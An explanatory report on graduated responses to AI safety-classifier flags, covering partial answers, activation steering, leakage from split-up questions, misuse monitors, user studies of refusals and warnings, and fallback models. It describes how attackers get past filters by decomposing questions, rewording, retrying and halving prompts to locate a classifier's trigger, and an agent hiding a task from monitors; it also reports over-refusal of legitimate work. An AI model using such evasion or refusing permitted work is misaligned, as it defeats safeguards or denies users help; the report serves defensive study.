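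In the tests, an automatic grader applied OpenAI's policy, much as the reward model had done in training, and a model can learn to satisfy that kind of grader without becoming safer in practice. The human ratings are a useful check because the reviewers never saw the policy. But OpenAI recruited people with a good record on general knowledge work, and most of them probably know little about explosives, so they could easily miss the one detail that a bomb-maker lacks. The prompts were a sample of ordinary traffic, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when someone keeps rewording a request until the partial answer contains what they need.

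### Training for constructive answers

*Oyster-I* (2025), a report from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a model of the same name that also learned through training to give partial answers. Its developers are mainly concerned with users who mean no harm. In one of their examples, a student whose thesis defence is less than two days away asks for a pirated copy of Photoshop. A bare refusal gets a satisfaction score of 0.2 out of 1. A better answer would recognise the deadline and suggest legal or free software.

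To produce training data, the developers had one evaluator check a draft answer for safety and another check how well it would satisfy the user. They revised the answer after each check. A safety revision could change any part of the plan behind the answer, but a revision for satisfaction could not touch the parts that dealt with safety. The model then learned to prefer the better versions, as judged by this score:

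score = satisfaction − 2 × risk

Here risk is 0 for a safe answer and 1 for an unsafe one. Converting the safety scores in the earlier invented example to risk (1 − *s*) gives the fully detailed answer a score of −1, the slightly excessive one −0.1 and the safe partial answer 0.4. Subtracting risk therefore ranks a dangerous answer below a useless one, whereas OpenAI's multiplication gives the dangerous answer zero and a useless refusal almost zero.

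Alibaba's team tested several models on 383 queries. Of these, 101 were harmless, 182 were risky but well meant, and 100 were adversarial. Safety specialists rated the answers, and they put themselves in the user's place to judge whether the user would return to the system.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Willingness to return (0 to 1) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyster-I | 95.0% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
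| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B (Oyster-I before this training) | 83.0% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.5% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI o1 | 93.5% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Oyster-I and GPT-5 tie only because the formula multiplies risk by two. Oyster-I scores higher with a larger multiplier, and GPT-5 with a smaller one. When an AI judge supplied the ratings instead, the two models tied at a multiplier of about three. The value of a partial answer therefore depends partly on how many satisfied users a provider thinks it takes to outweigh one unsafe answer, and that number should be far larger for weapons than for software piracy.

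GPT-5 answered the adversarial queries safely 79% of the time, compared with about 94% for Oyster-I. Many of GPT-5's failures may not have been serious, since the report's example is a string of insults that a user tricked the model into writing. Alibaba developed Oyster-I and also designed the test, and it had used the AI judge to help prepare Oyster-I's training data.

### Steering a model towards alternatives

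*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining the model. It uses activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it writes. The technique relies on the observation that some behaviours correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations, so shifting the activations along a direction produces more of that behaviour.

ALTSTEER uses two directions in the model's activations, one for refusal and one for offering alternatives. The researchers computed the refusal direction by taking the model's average activations on harmful prompts it refused and subtracting the average on those it answered. For the alternatives direction, they had the model refuse the same prompts in two styles, either in a single sentence or with an added reason and safe suggestion. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two styles and removed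 any overlap with the refusal direction.

Before the model starts writing, ALTSTEER measures how closely its activations line up with the refusal direction, averaged over all the model's layers. If the average is zero or less, the model answers normally. If it is positive, ALTSTEER adds both directions to the activations, with strengths that change as the answer gets longer:

refusal strength = initial refusal strength × (1 − √(*i*/*T*))

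alternative strength = initial alternative strength × (1 + √(*i*/*T*))

*i* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and *T* is the maximum length, 512. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, after 128 tokens the strength for refusal had fallen from 1.5 to 0.75 and the strength for alternatives had risen from 1.0 to 1.5, so the answer starts as a refusal and turns into advice.

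On four sets of harmful prompts, steering raised the share of Llama's answers that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of those alternatives that leaked harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Together, these increases raised the share of all harmful prompts that drew a leaking alternative from about 2% to about 13%. When the researchers left out the refusal direction, a quarter of the alternatives leaked. In one case, the model agreed to write a "toy" attack on a website as a supposedly safe alternative.

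Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, already responded to 84.3% of the harmful prompts with safe alternatives. Steering slightly lowered that figure, to 83.1%, and raised the leakage rate from 6.1% to 8.0%. The method therefore has little benefit for a model that already gives constructive refusals.

GPT-4o graded these answers. Three people checked 200 of its leakage judgements, and the majority agreed with it on 98% of them. A smaller version of GPT-4o flagged leaks in 15.8% of answers, about twice the larger model's 7.7%. ALTSTEER produced the most safe alternatives under both judges, but the absolute leakage figures are uncertain.

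The base-rate problem also applies to ALTSTEER's trigger. On Llama, the trigger caught 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that activated it were harmful. But about 39% of the test prompts were harmful. These figures imply that the trigger activated on about 2% of harmless prompts. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, fewer than 0.4% of activations would be correct.

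The harm from such false activations depends on what the steering does to a harmless answer. With ALTSTEER, Llama's score on school maths problems fell only from 74.6% to 74.3%. With CAST, an earlier steering method whose trigger reacted to many maths questions, the score fell to 0.4%. Steering a model towards refusal can ruin an answer completely, whereas a fallback still gives a wrongly flagged user a full answer from another model.

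A simpler method was slightly better than ALTSTEER at producing refusals with alternatives. Kwon and colleagues used a list of phrases to detect bare refusals and asked the model to rewrite each one with a safe guideline added. This method produced more refusals with alternatives on three of the four sets of prompts and the same number on the fourth. It needed an average of 1.6 model calls per prompt instead of one. The comparison did not count leaks, so it is unclear whether the rewritten answers were as safe.

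### Which methods respond to a flag

Strictly speaking, only some of these methods are graduated responses to classifier flags. Safe-completion training and Oyster-I build the milder behaviour into the model, so it can give a partial answer without any classifier flagging the request.

| Method | What sets off the partial answer | What the provider has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion training | The model's own reasoning about the policy | The model, through training |
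| Oyster-I | The model's own reasoning about risk and intent | The model, through training |
| ALTSTEER | A score computed from the model's activations | The activations, while the model writes |
| Rewriting bare refusals | A detector that reads the finished answer | Nothing in the model, but some answers take a second call |
| Extra instructions after a flag | A safety classifier | The instructions the model receives |

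ALTSTEER comes closest to combining a flag and a response in a single system. However, its score measures whether the model is inclined to refuse, not whether the request is dangerous. If a harmful prompt doesn't incline the model to refuse, steering never starts, and the user may get a full answer.

A provider can change a classifier's threshold in an afternoon, but changing trained behaviour takes another round of training. A partial answer that comes from training also produces no flag to count against an account, so the provider still needs a classifier to notice someone who collects hundreds of such answers. OpenAI used both this kind of training and a classifier with GPT-5.

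### When harmless pieces add up

The main objection to partial answers is that someone could collect harmless pieces and assemble them into something dangerous. Yuan and colleagues' graders looked at one answer at a time, so their results do not measure this risk. Glukhov and colleagues, whose measure of leakage appears in the theory above, tested the idea on models from 2024.

That measure includes the attacker's final confidence because relative growth in confidence can be misleading on its own. If one attacker's confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% and another's rises from 10% to 90%, both increase ninefold, but only the second attacker can act on the answer. Under this measure, the second attacker's gain is 100 times as large.

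The test used 744 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At least one of two safety filters flagged each question when it was asked directly. In one case, the attacker's model had to pick the genetic change that would make a dangerous bacterium develop faster. Its confidence in the correct option rose from 10% to 98.5% after the larger model answered its three textbook questions about what certain genes do, a leakage of about 3.3 bits. A jailbreak that disguised the same question as a research proposal raised the confidence to 80%, a leakage of 2.4 bits.

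Glukhov and colleagues first posted the paper in July 2024, and its figures are now mostly of historical interest. The attackers were small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the models they questioned had about 70 billion. Today's attackers can use much better open-weight models to break up a question. But a better model also contains more knowledge to begin with, so questioning another model would add less. It is therefore unclear whether leakage would be higher or lower now. The questions were also only stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, because the experts who wrote the original set avoided explicitly dangerous material.

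In the older experiment, the attacker received nothing when a filter flagged a request or answer, which amounts to a hard block. The attack still worked because most of its questions never triggered a flag. This weakness does not depend on the models' abilities or on whether a flag leads to a hard block or a partial answer.

Partial answers could still make the problem worse by showing the attacker what to ask next, even if they contain only what the model would tell anyone who asked for it directly. Many of the failed attacks in the experiment went wrong because the small model wrote poor questions, such as one about a computer program that it had not included. GPT-5's calculation template for the fireworks question would have listed the quantities that matter, leaving only the values to find. Other dangerous questions are about a single fact, such as the harmful dose of a poison, and can't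 be broken into useful pieces. A partial answer that leaves out that fact protects it as well as a refusal does.

### Limiting leakage over many answers

As a defence, Glukhov and his co-authors propose to cap the total leakage over a given number of exchanges. They call this information censorship. The cap has to hold for the worst case, meaning for any attacker in a defined group and for any series of questions. Checking every possible series is impractical, so they show how to build a limit for a series out of a limit on each exchange. If each of *k* replies can leak at most ε on average, then:

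total expected leakage ≤ *k* × ε + a term for how the replies depend on one another

Even under favourable conditions, where the last term is zero, a provider that wanted to keep the total below 1 bit could allow about 0.17 bits per reply to someone who asks six questions, but only 0.001 bits to someone who asks 1,000. Honest customers also send thousands of requests, so a limit strict enough to stop patient attackers would give those customers very little information in each reply.

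The researchers also derive an upper bound on what an honest user can learn from a reply under such a cap. The bound falls as the user's questions overlap more with dangerous knowledge. A virologist would therefore lose a great deal, while a cook would lose little, and virologists already receive an unusually large share of false flags. The defence is still a mathematical standard rather than a working filter, because a provider applying it would need to know every dangerous question and what each attacker already believes about the answer.

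### Monitoring the whole series

A more practical reply to the objection is to judge the whole series of requests as well as each request. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how well monitors can do this. They started with 582 harmful tasks, each of which earlier researchers had split into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests, typically seven, along with 583 harmless series for comparison. A language model simulated both an AI agent carrying out the requests and the tools the agent used.

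The best monitors read the conversation and judged what the agent was doing. On the split-up tasks they reached an AUC of 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen harmful series got a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. Pieces that look harmless separately can therefore be recognisable as harmful together. Judging the agent's actions as well as the content of the messages helped most when the malicious instruction came from outside the conversation, such as in an email the agent read.

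Recognising the harm in time was harder. Pramod and colleagues credited a monitor only if its first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the attacker's goal was completed. In one of their simulated conversations, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, then collects passwords, and at message 68 sends stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come too late. For the split-up tasks, the window for a correct first flag was typically ten messages long, and all 17 monitor set-ups were poor at hitting it.

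A provider's options depend on when the flag arrives. If it arrives before the dangerous piece, the provider can still give a partial answer or add an extra check. Once the agent has finished the task, the provider can only act against the account, although that may prevent the next attempt.

False positives are a problem here too. When Pramod and colleagues measured how many harmful series the monitors caught, they allowed false flags on up to 10% of the harmless ones. A company that reviews a small number of high-risk accounts might accept that rate. But if only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, at best one flag in 1,000 would be right. A provider would need a much stricter threshold, and the monitor would then miss more of the harmful series.

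Attackers can also make split-up tasks harder to recognise by mixing in unrelated harmless requests, as Chen and colleagues (2025) found in earlier work described by Pramod and colleagues. In a related experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026), an AI agent spread a hidden task over several contributions to a software project. Monitors that simply saw more of the history missed the task, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

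Each conversation in the benchmark was continuous, so the monitor had access to every piece. Glukhov's attacker asked each question in a new conversation. To detect this, a provider has to link conversations from the same account, and perhaps link several accounts that belong to one person. The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic run over stored conversations are meant to link those from the same account. If the attacker splits the questions between two companies' models, neither provider has the whole series.

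## Experiments with people: refusals, partial answers and warnings

The reviewers who compared OpenAI's models judged answers to other people's questions, so they lost nothing when a model refused. In other studies, people rated responses to requests they made themselves, or researchers measured what people did after a refusal or a warning. The best evidence on warnings comes from social media and search engines. None of the studies below tested notices from an AI provider's safety classifier.

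### How people rate refusals and partial answers

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States put eight questions each to simulated chatbots. Every question came with a motive to act out. Someone asking how companies prevent network intrusions, for example, played either an IT specialist or a hacker. The participants then read a prewritten response and rated it from 1 to 7. These averages follow from the study's regression estimates:

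| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

The partial answer reduced satisfaction by less than half as much as the bare refusal. But the study's partial answers were vague on purpose and included no notice that anything was missing, so they were closer to hidden responses than to open ones. Participants still rated them about as transparent as refusals with a reason, presumably because many didn't notice the omission. GPT-5's open refusal to give the fireworks specifications is closer to the study's refusals with an offer of related information, which scored much lower. An openly partial answer that gives real help might score anywhere between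 the two.

In the coefficients published by Zheng and colleagues, bare refusals lowered satisfaction more for people with innocent motives than for people with malicious ones, although the paper reports that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals. The regression included the motive, the response and whether the safeguard had acted correctly, but in this design the first two determine the third, so the regression cannot separate their effects. Adding up the coefficients for each group avoids this problem. Compared with satisfaction when an innocent question was answered in full, satisfaction after a bare refusal was 3.9 points lower for people with innocent motives and 3.3 points lower for people with malicious ones. After a partial answer, it was about 1.6 points lower for both groups. For an honest person wrongly flagged by a filter, a partial answer therefore avoided about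 60% of the loss in satisfaction.

These figures come from role-play with mild questions ("How do vaccines work?"), and nobody had to use the answers. A toxicologist who relied on a vague answer might discover the problem only later, and would then probably rate the answer far lower.

Explaining a refusal helps, but perhaps only when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 exchanges on a scale from 1 to 5. Among participants who saw two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. Among those who saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The chatbot refused for lack of information, not for safety, and it always gave one of the same two short reasons, so people may have tired of the wording. The result is still discouraging for biologists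 and security researchers, who get many false flags and would see a stock explanation repeatedly.

Participants in the same experiment preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. A provider that chose its responses only by user satisfaction could therefore end up giving people false answers instead of refusals.

Ratings of a single exchange also don't measure what happens afterwards. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) draws on 53 survey responses and 16 interviews about mental-health conversations with language models. It treats a refusal as an experience that starts with what the user expected and continues through any referral to other help and what came of it.

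### What people do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured user behaviour in existing chat logs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Kireyev compared near-identical prompts, some refused and some answered, to estimate how much a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message.

The logs gave precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. A refusal lowered that chance by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six. Comparing refused users with everyone else would have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Adjusting for this shrank the gap from 21 points to 3 for one model, Koala-13b.

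Users who stay after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-blank messages after a refusal repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of these messages, compared with 4.6% after an answer. Blank messages made up 41% of all the messages this group sent after a refusal. Each one made the model try again, and the new response often contained what the model had just refused to write. A safety classifier that judges the prompt should be harder to bypass this way, since it will usually give the same result for the same text.

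The logs come from research chat sites whose users include many enthusiasts and testers, and several of the models date from 2023. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to ordinary consumer products. The refusals came from the models themselves, so a classifier's block with a standard notice might have a different effect.

### What warnings changed on social media

A warning might change behaviour by giving someone a moment to reconsider, by making a penalty seem likely, or by teaching them a rule they didn't know. Field studies on Twitter and Facebook provide some evidence about each explanation, but none completely separates one from the others.

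*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a randomized trial of a pause before posting, with 219,052 Twitter users. When someone in the treatment group tried to post a reply that a classifier scored as offensive, Twitter showed them the text again and let them post, edit or delete it. Over six weeks, the treatment group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, and their total number of replies did not change significantly. Some of the effect came later, as 12.9% fewer people in the treatment group went on to write a fifth offensive reply.

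However, users posted 69% of the flagged replies unchanged despite the prompt, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. They cancelled 11% of the time when they first saw the prompt, and less often as it became familiar. Of 100 edits the researchers classified, 37 made the reply less offensive, but 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The researchers describe the prompt as displaying the whole reply without singling out a word, so these users had guessed what the filter detected.

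A threat works only if the person believes the penalty is likely and wants to avoid it. For *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues chose 4,327 Twitter users who regularly used hateful language and followed someone whom Twitter had just suspended. They sent most of these users a public tweet warning that they could be suspended too. Around 7% of the warned users' tweets had been hateful before the warning. That share fell by about a tenth for a week, but the effect had disappeared a month later.

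Six versions of the tweet stressed, to different degrees, what users would lose if suspended, the credibility of the threat or the legitimacy of the warning. The two tweets about loss seemed to have the least effect, and neither had a statistically clear effect on its own. The largest fall, perhaps 15–20%, came from a polite tweet that told users they had every right to express themselves before mentioning suspension, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). The differences between versions were too small to rank them with confidence. But if fear of suspension explained the effect, the tweets about loss should have worked better, and Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language.

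The study that best fits rule learning was not randomized. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook usually hid comments that scored above one threshold, and usually deleted those above a higher threshold and warned their authors. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in their authors' later behaviour is probably an effect of the action taken.

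For people without a recent violation, deleting a comment with a warning roughly halved rule-breaking over the next week. They had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted per person than people just below the threshold, who had 0.23. They also commented less at first. After four weeks, the reduction in rule-breaking remained, but the drop in commenting was no longer statistically clear. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on rule-breaking or commenting.

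That pattern is consistent with people learning from the warning. But deletion also removed the comment and suggested that a suspension might follow, and the two thresholds catch different comments, so the study can't isolate the warning's effect. Katsaros and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Reddit, where Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) found that people who received an explanation for a removed post were less likely to have later posts removed. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) describes a feature Reddit has since tried, which shows users relevant guidance before they post so that they can change the text first.

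### How far the results carry over

Social media warnings mostly reached people who had done what the warning was about. When Twitter had outside reviewers check a sample of the replies its classifier would flag, they judged 95% of them toxic. But in the worked example at the start, under 2% of an AI provider's flags are correct, so a warning about dangerous biology would go mainly to people with nothing to reconsider and no rule to learn. A pause would delay them by a few seconds, but a threat could scare them away from legitimate work.

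Posting in public also differs from typing to a chatbot. Someone about to insult a stranger may be angry and may regret it in a minute, and other people will see the result. A person planning an attack is unlikely to drop the plan because of a prompt to reconsider. In the Twitter trial, people who went on to write many offensive replies cancelled the first one as often as everyone else did, so prompts can influence frequent offenders. But even they were mostly swearing at people. If one user in a million is dangerous, an average fall of 6% doesn't show how a prompt would affect that user.

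The nearest evidence on private, motivated users comes from a search engine on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) covers about 20 million searches, of which 3.1 million contained terms associated with child sexual abuse material. The search engine blocked those searches and displayed a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. On seven days it chose the warning's wording at random. A neutral message led to a click on a help link 12% of the time, and the most effective message, about harm to children, roughly 20%.

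Neither the wording of the new warnings nor the switch from the old warning page measurably changed how often people made the banned searches. This comparison was between different warnings, so it doesn't show that having a warning is useless. The search engine also kept no records that would show whether a particular person stopped. The results do suggest that better wording can direct some people to help without deterring the rest from searching.

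Ó Ciardha and colleagues also review results from the ordinary web. On Pornhub, 82% of the 2.8 million people who triggered a warning and a chatbot made no further search of this kind in that session, though the figure doesn't show how many would have stopped anyway. In other experiments, warnings that mentioned the police or the tracing of internet addresses made people more likely to turn back. That threat is hardly believable on Tor, and it would be equally weak against an attacker who uses disposable accounts. An honest customer with a company account, however, has a lot to lose.

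*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a trial that recruited 2,800 people. Banners above a private chat changed what participants thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A provider therefore cannot assume that a notice works because users say they took it seriously.

### How specific a warning should be

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a toxicologist's question. A more detailed notice about the flag would make it easier for the toxicologist to ask again successfully, but an attacker would receive the same notice.

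| What the notice tells the user | What an honest user gains | What someone probing gains |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the request was blocked | Knows to try other wording | The flag itself |
| The subject, such as biology | Can tell which part of a long request caused trouble | Which classifier to work around |
| The published rule, and what help is still available | Can ask for the permitted part or correct a misunderstanding | Little more than the subject, if the rule is already public |
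| The sentence that raised the score | Can fix the wording at once | A place to start the search |

The last row reveals much more than the others because it describes the classifier, while a rule describes only what the provider won't help with. If one sentence in a 16-sentence prompt causes the flag, an attacker without a hint can find it in four queries by repeatedly halving the prompt, and about two of those queries will be flagged. Avoiding those two flags matters a great deal if the account is allowed only two or three. A hint also gives the attacker the starting point that some of Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers never found.

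The best default seems to be a notice that names the published rule and the help still available. A wrongly flagged user then learns what the classifier mistook the request for. Since the flag is probably wrong, the notice should leave room for error ("this may fall under our rule on toxins") instead of accusing the user, and the Twitter results give some reason to word it politely. For spam or insults, the provider could also point to the sentence that triggered the flag, because one more message getting past the classifier does little damage and people will often guess the trigger anyway. For biological weapons, the provider might name only the subject and offer a way to appeal. Users with verified access could see more detail.

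How much detail to give depends on how many more honest requests and how many more harmful ones would succeed as a result, and none of these studies measured either. Suppose, in the worked example, that naming the rule lets 1,000 more of the 5,000 wrongly flagged requests succeed on a second attempt, along with five more of the 95 harmful ones. The extra detail is worthwhile if one more harmful answer does less damage than blocking 200 honest requests, which is plausible for spam but clearly false for a nerve agent.

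### A trial that would settle it

A provider could measure both quantities by testing the four notices with the same classifier on two separate groups. Kireyev points out that experiments on refusals raise an ethical problem because they require giving some users answers that the policy would normally withhold. Varying the notice avoids this problem because every flagged request is still blocked.

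The first group would be ordinary users whose requests the classifier flags in a less dangerous subject, such as routine cybersecurity. The provider would randomly assign each account one version of the notice. Experts who didn't know which version a user had seen would later decide which flags were wrong. The main result would be the share of wrongly flagged users who got a useful answer in the same session. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%, the trial would need about 1,500 wrongly flagged users per version. It should run for at least a month, because Twitter users responded less to a prompt they had seen before.

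The second group would be paid testers, who would try to get past the filter on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, with a prize for success. The provider would count the queries, flags and accounts each tester needed. If results typically vary threefold from one tester to another, about 50 testers per version would be enough to detect a doubling in the number of queries needed. New testers should then start from the earlier testers' notes, since real attackers share what they learn.

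If naming the rule helped honest users and left the testers' effort unchanged, the provider could use that notice for everyone. If it halved the testers' effort, the provider would have to limit that detail to low-risk subjects and verified users. The result would hold only for that classifier and subject, so a provider could not assume that a notice safe for cybersecurity would also be safe for biology.

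## Deployed systems: handing flagged requests to another model

Even a well-worded notice leaves a wrongly flagged user without an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic now run systems that send flagged requests to a different model to answer. They do this for two kinds of risk, which require different models. If an answer might help someone build a weapon, the provider needs a less capable model, so that nobody can get more information than that model can provide. A more careful model, which may also be the more capable one, is needed when a clumsy answer might hurt the person asking.

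### Routing to a more careful model

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and OpenAI said that they followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

Complaints followed later that month, many from paying subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, and found another model answering their emotional or personal messages. They objected that they had not agreed to the switch and could not turn it off. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system routed individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

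A user wrongly flagged by this system may get a more capable model but still loses the one they chose. Someone who is sad but in no danger, for example, has their model replaced partway through a conversation. The system also named the new model only when users asked, which came close to hiding the response. Judging whether the routing works requires data on how distressed people fare afterwards, which a count of flags doesn't provide.

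### How the fallback became automatic

Falling back to a less capable model was optional at first. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains that when a classifier blocked a message to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the user could choose to continue the conversation on Claude Sonnet 4. The filters were meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they also reacted to text that resembled a cipher, including the strings of letters and digits that label saved versions of code. A programmer flagged for that reason probably lost little by moving to Sonnet 4. Developers whose own programs used Sonnet 4.5 had more to do, because the answer stopped and their programs had to reset the conversation.

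In February 2026, OpenAI made the switch automatic for cybersecurity. Its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI rated "High" for cyber capability under its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come before a repair or an attack. It also warns that, while OpenAI calibrates the classifiers, they might affect legitimate developers and security professionals.

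According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide to OpenAI's command-line coding tool, the system sends the whole flagged request to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, and displays a notice. If an account is flagged repeatedly, OpenAI can send all of that account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user verifies their identity or the restriction expires. GPT-5.2 also refuses security questions more readily, so a security engineer may wait for the handover and still get a refusal.

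Almost at once, in February, a fault made the system flag too many requests, and developers doing ordinary work were moved to GPT-5.2. Complaints continued, and in April one user reported a flag while tidying the interface of their own program, and another while preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. These reports can't establish an error rate, because users don't report the requests that weren't flagged. However, each error does more harm when the system reroutes a whole account. A developer whose coding agent sends 1,000 harmless requests a week might lose the better model for all of them because of a handful of false flags.

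When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another) would automatically fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted and which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations. The classifiers and the fallback therefore allowed Anthropic to sell the model to everyone.

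### What happens to a flagged request on Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers look for four kinds of content in everything the model reads:

- offensive cybersecurity techniques, such as writing malware
- a large share of dual-use biology, including virology, toxicology and drug design
- attempts at distillation
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier AI models, such as designing chips for machine learning

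All four are meant to lead to a visible switch. (Fable 5 also launched with one hidden safeguard, which Anthropic reversed the same month.) The choice of fallback model depends on the subject of the flag. Anthropic's help pages give these pairings for its recent models:

| Reason for the flag | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
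| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No such check |

Opus 5 can take over biology questions because Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. But Opus 5 is skilled enough at cybersecurity to need a fallback itself, so it cannot take over questions in that area.

If a classifier acts before the answer starts, the fallback model answers the question instead, and the user waits slightly longer. If it acts partway through an answer that the user is already reading, the text stays on the screen and the fallback model continues from there. In Anthropic's launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) promise developers that a fallback never discards text the user has already received. When a developer's program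 asks for the whole answer at once, the system leaves out the unfinished part and the fallback model starts over.

In Anthropic's own apps, a notice explains the switch and a label shows which model answered. The conversation stays on the fallback model unless the user changes it back, because the flagged text is still part of the conversation and the classifier would probably flag the next message too. For developers who use the fallback, Anthropic remembers the switch for about an hour and sends later messages in the conversation straight to the fallback model. This avoids running, and perhaps charging for, another attempt that the classifier would stop.

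Under this rule, a single false positive can affect many answers. Suppose a programmer exchanges 20 messages with Fable 5 and the classifier wrongly flags the third. Unless the programmer switches back, the weaker model writes 18 of the 20 answers. When a long job is divided among several AI agents, a false positive affects less of the work, because only the flagged agent changes model.

Developers who use the API have to request the fallback separately with every call. Bricken and colleagues warn that programs often build requests in several places, such as behind a "retry" button, and that the setting can be missing from any of them. The user then gets a refusal, as also happens when the fallback model is overloaded. Developers can easily miss these refusals because the API returns them as successful responses, which don't show up in error counts. The response includes the name of the model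 that answered, but the developer decides whether to pass that on, so someone using another company's product built on Fable may never be told that a different model answered.

### Why a fallback allows a wide safety margin

The safety margin is easiest to locate in cybersecurity, where Anthropic has published the categories that its Fable 5 classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
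|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an intrusion | Allow, with some mistakes |

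The margin lies mostly in the low-risk category and extends into the benign one. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Soon after the launch, the margin affected a user interviewed by CSO, a magazine for security executives. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said the system had moved his routine work on incident response and basic forensics off Fable 5. Anthropic's list puts incident response in the benign category.

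In return, the provider gets protection against small failures. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier starts flagging well before requests become dangerous, someone who gets slightly past its boundary reaches material that was probably harmless. Widening this margin would give no extra protection against a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful tasks. The margin grew after the launch, when Anthropic retrained the cybersecurity classifier in late June to stop a technique that outside researchers had reported, and accepted that it would flag more routine coding and debugging.

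A simple comparison shows why users might put up with this. Let *F* be the value of an answer from Fable, *O* the value of an answer from Opus, and *r* the share of a user's requests that Fable doesn't answer. Then the average value per request is:

with a fallback: (1 − *r*) × *F* + *r* × *O*

with hard blocks: (1 − *r*) × *F*

As long as Fable's answers are better, the first expression never falls below *O*, even if the classifier flags everything. A user with a fallback therefore does at least as well as a user who has only Opus, apart from the delay and any extra charges. With hard blocks, a user can do worse. If an answer from Opus is worth 70% of one from Fable, a user who is blocked on more than 30% of requests would be better off using Opus for everything.

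The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the same comparison in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an essay on the models' system card. He thought Anthropic would not have released the model without strong filters, so users who were sent back to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have been using Opus all of the time. He still wanted the company to reduce the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%.

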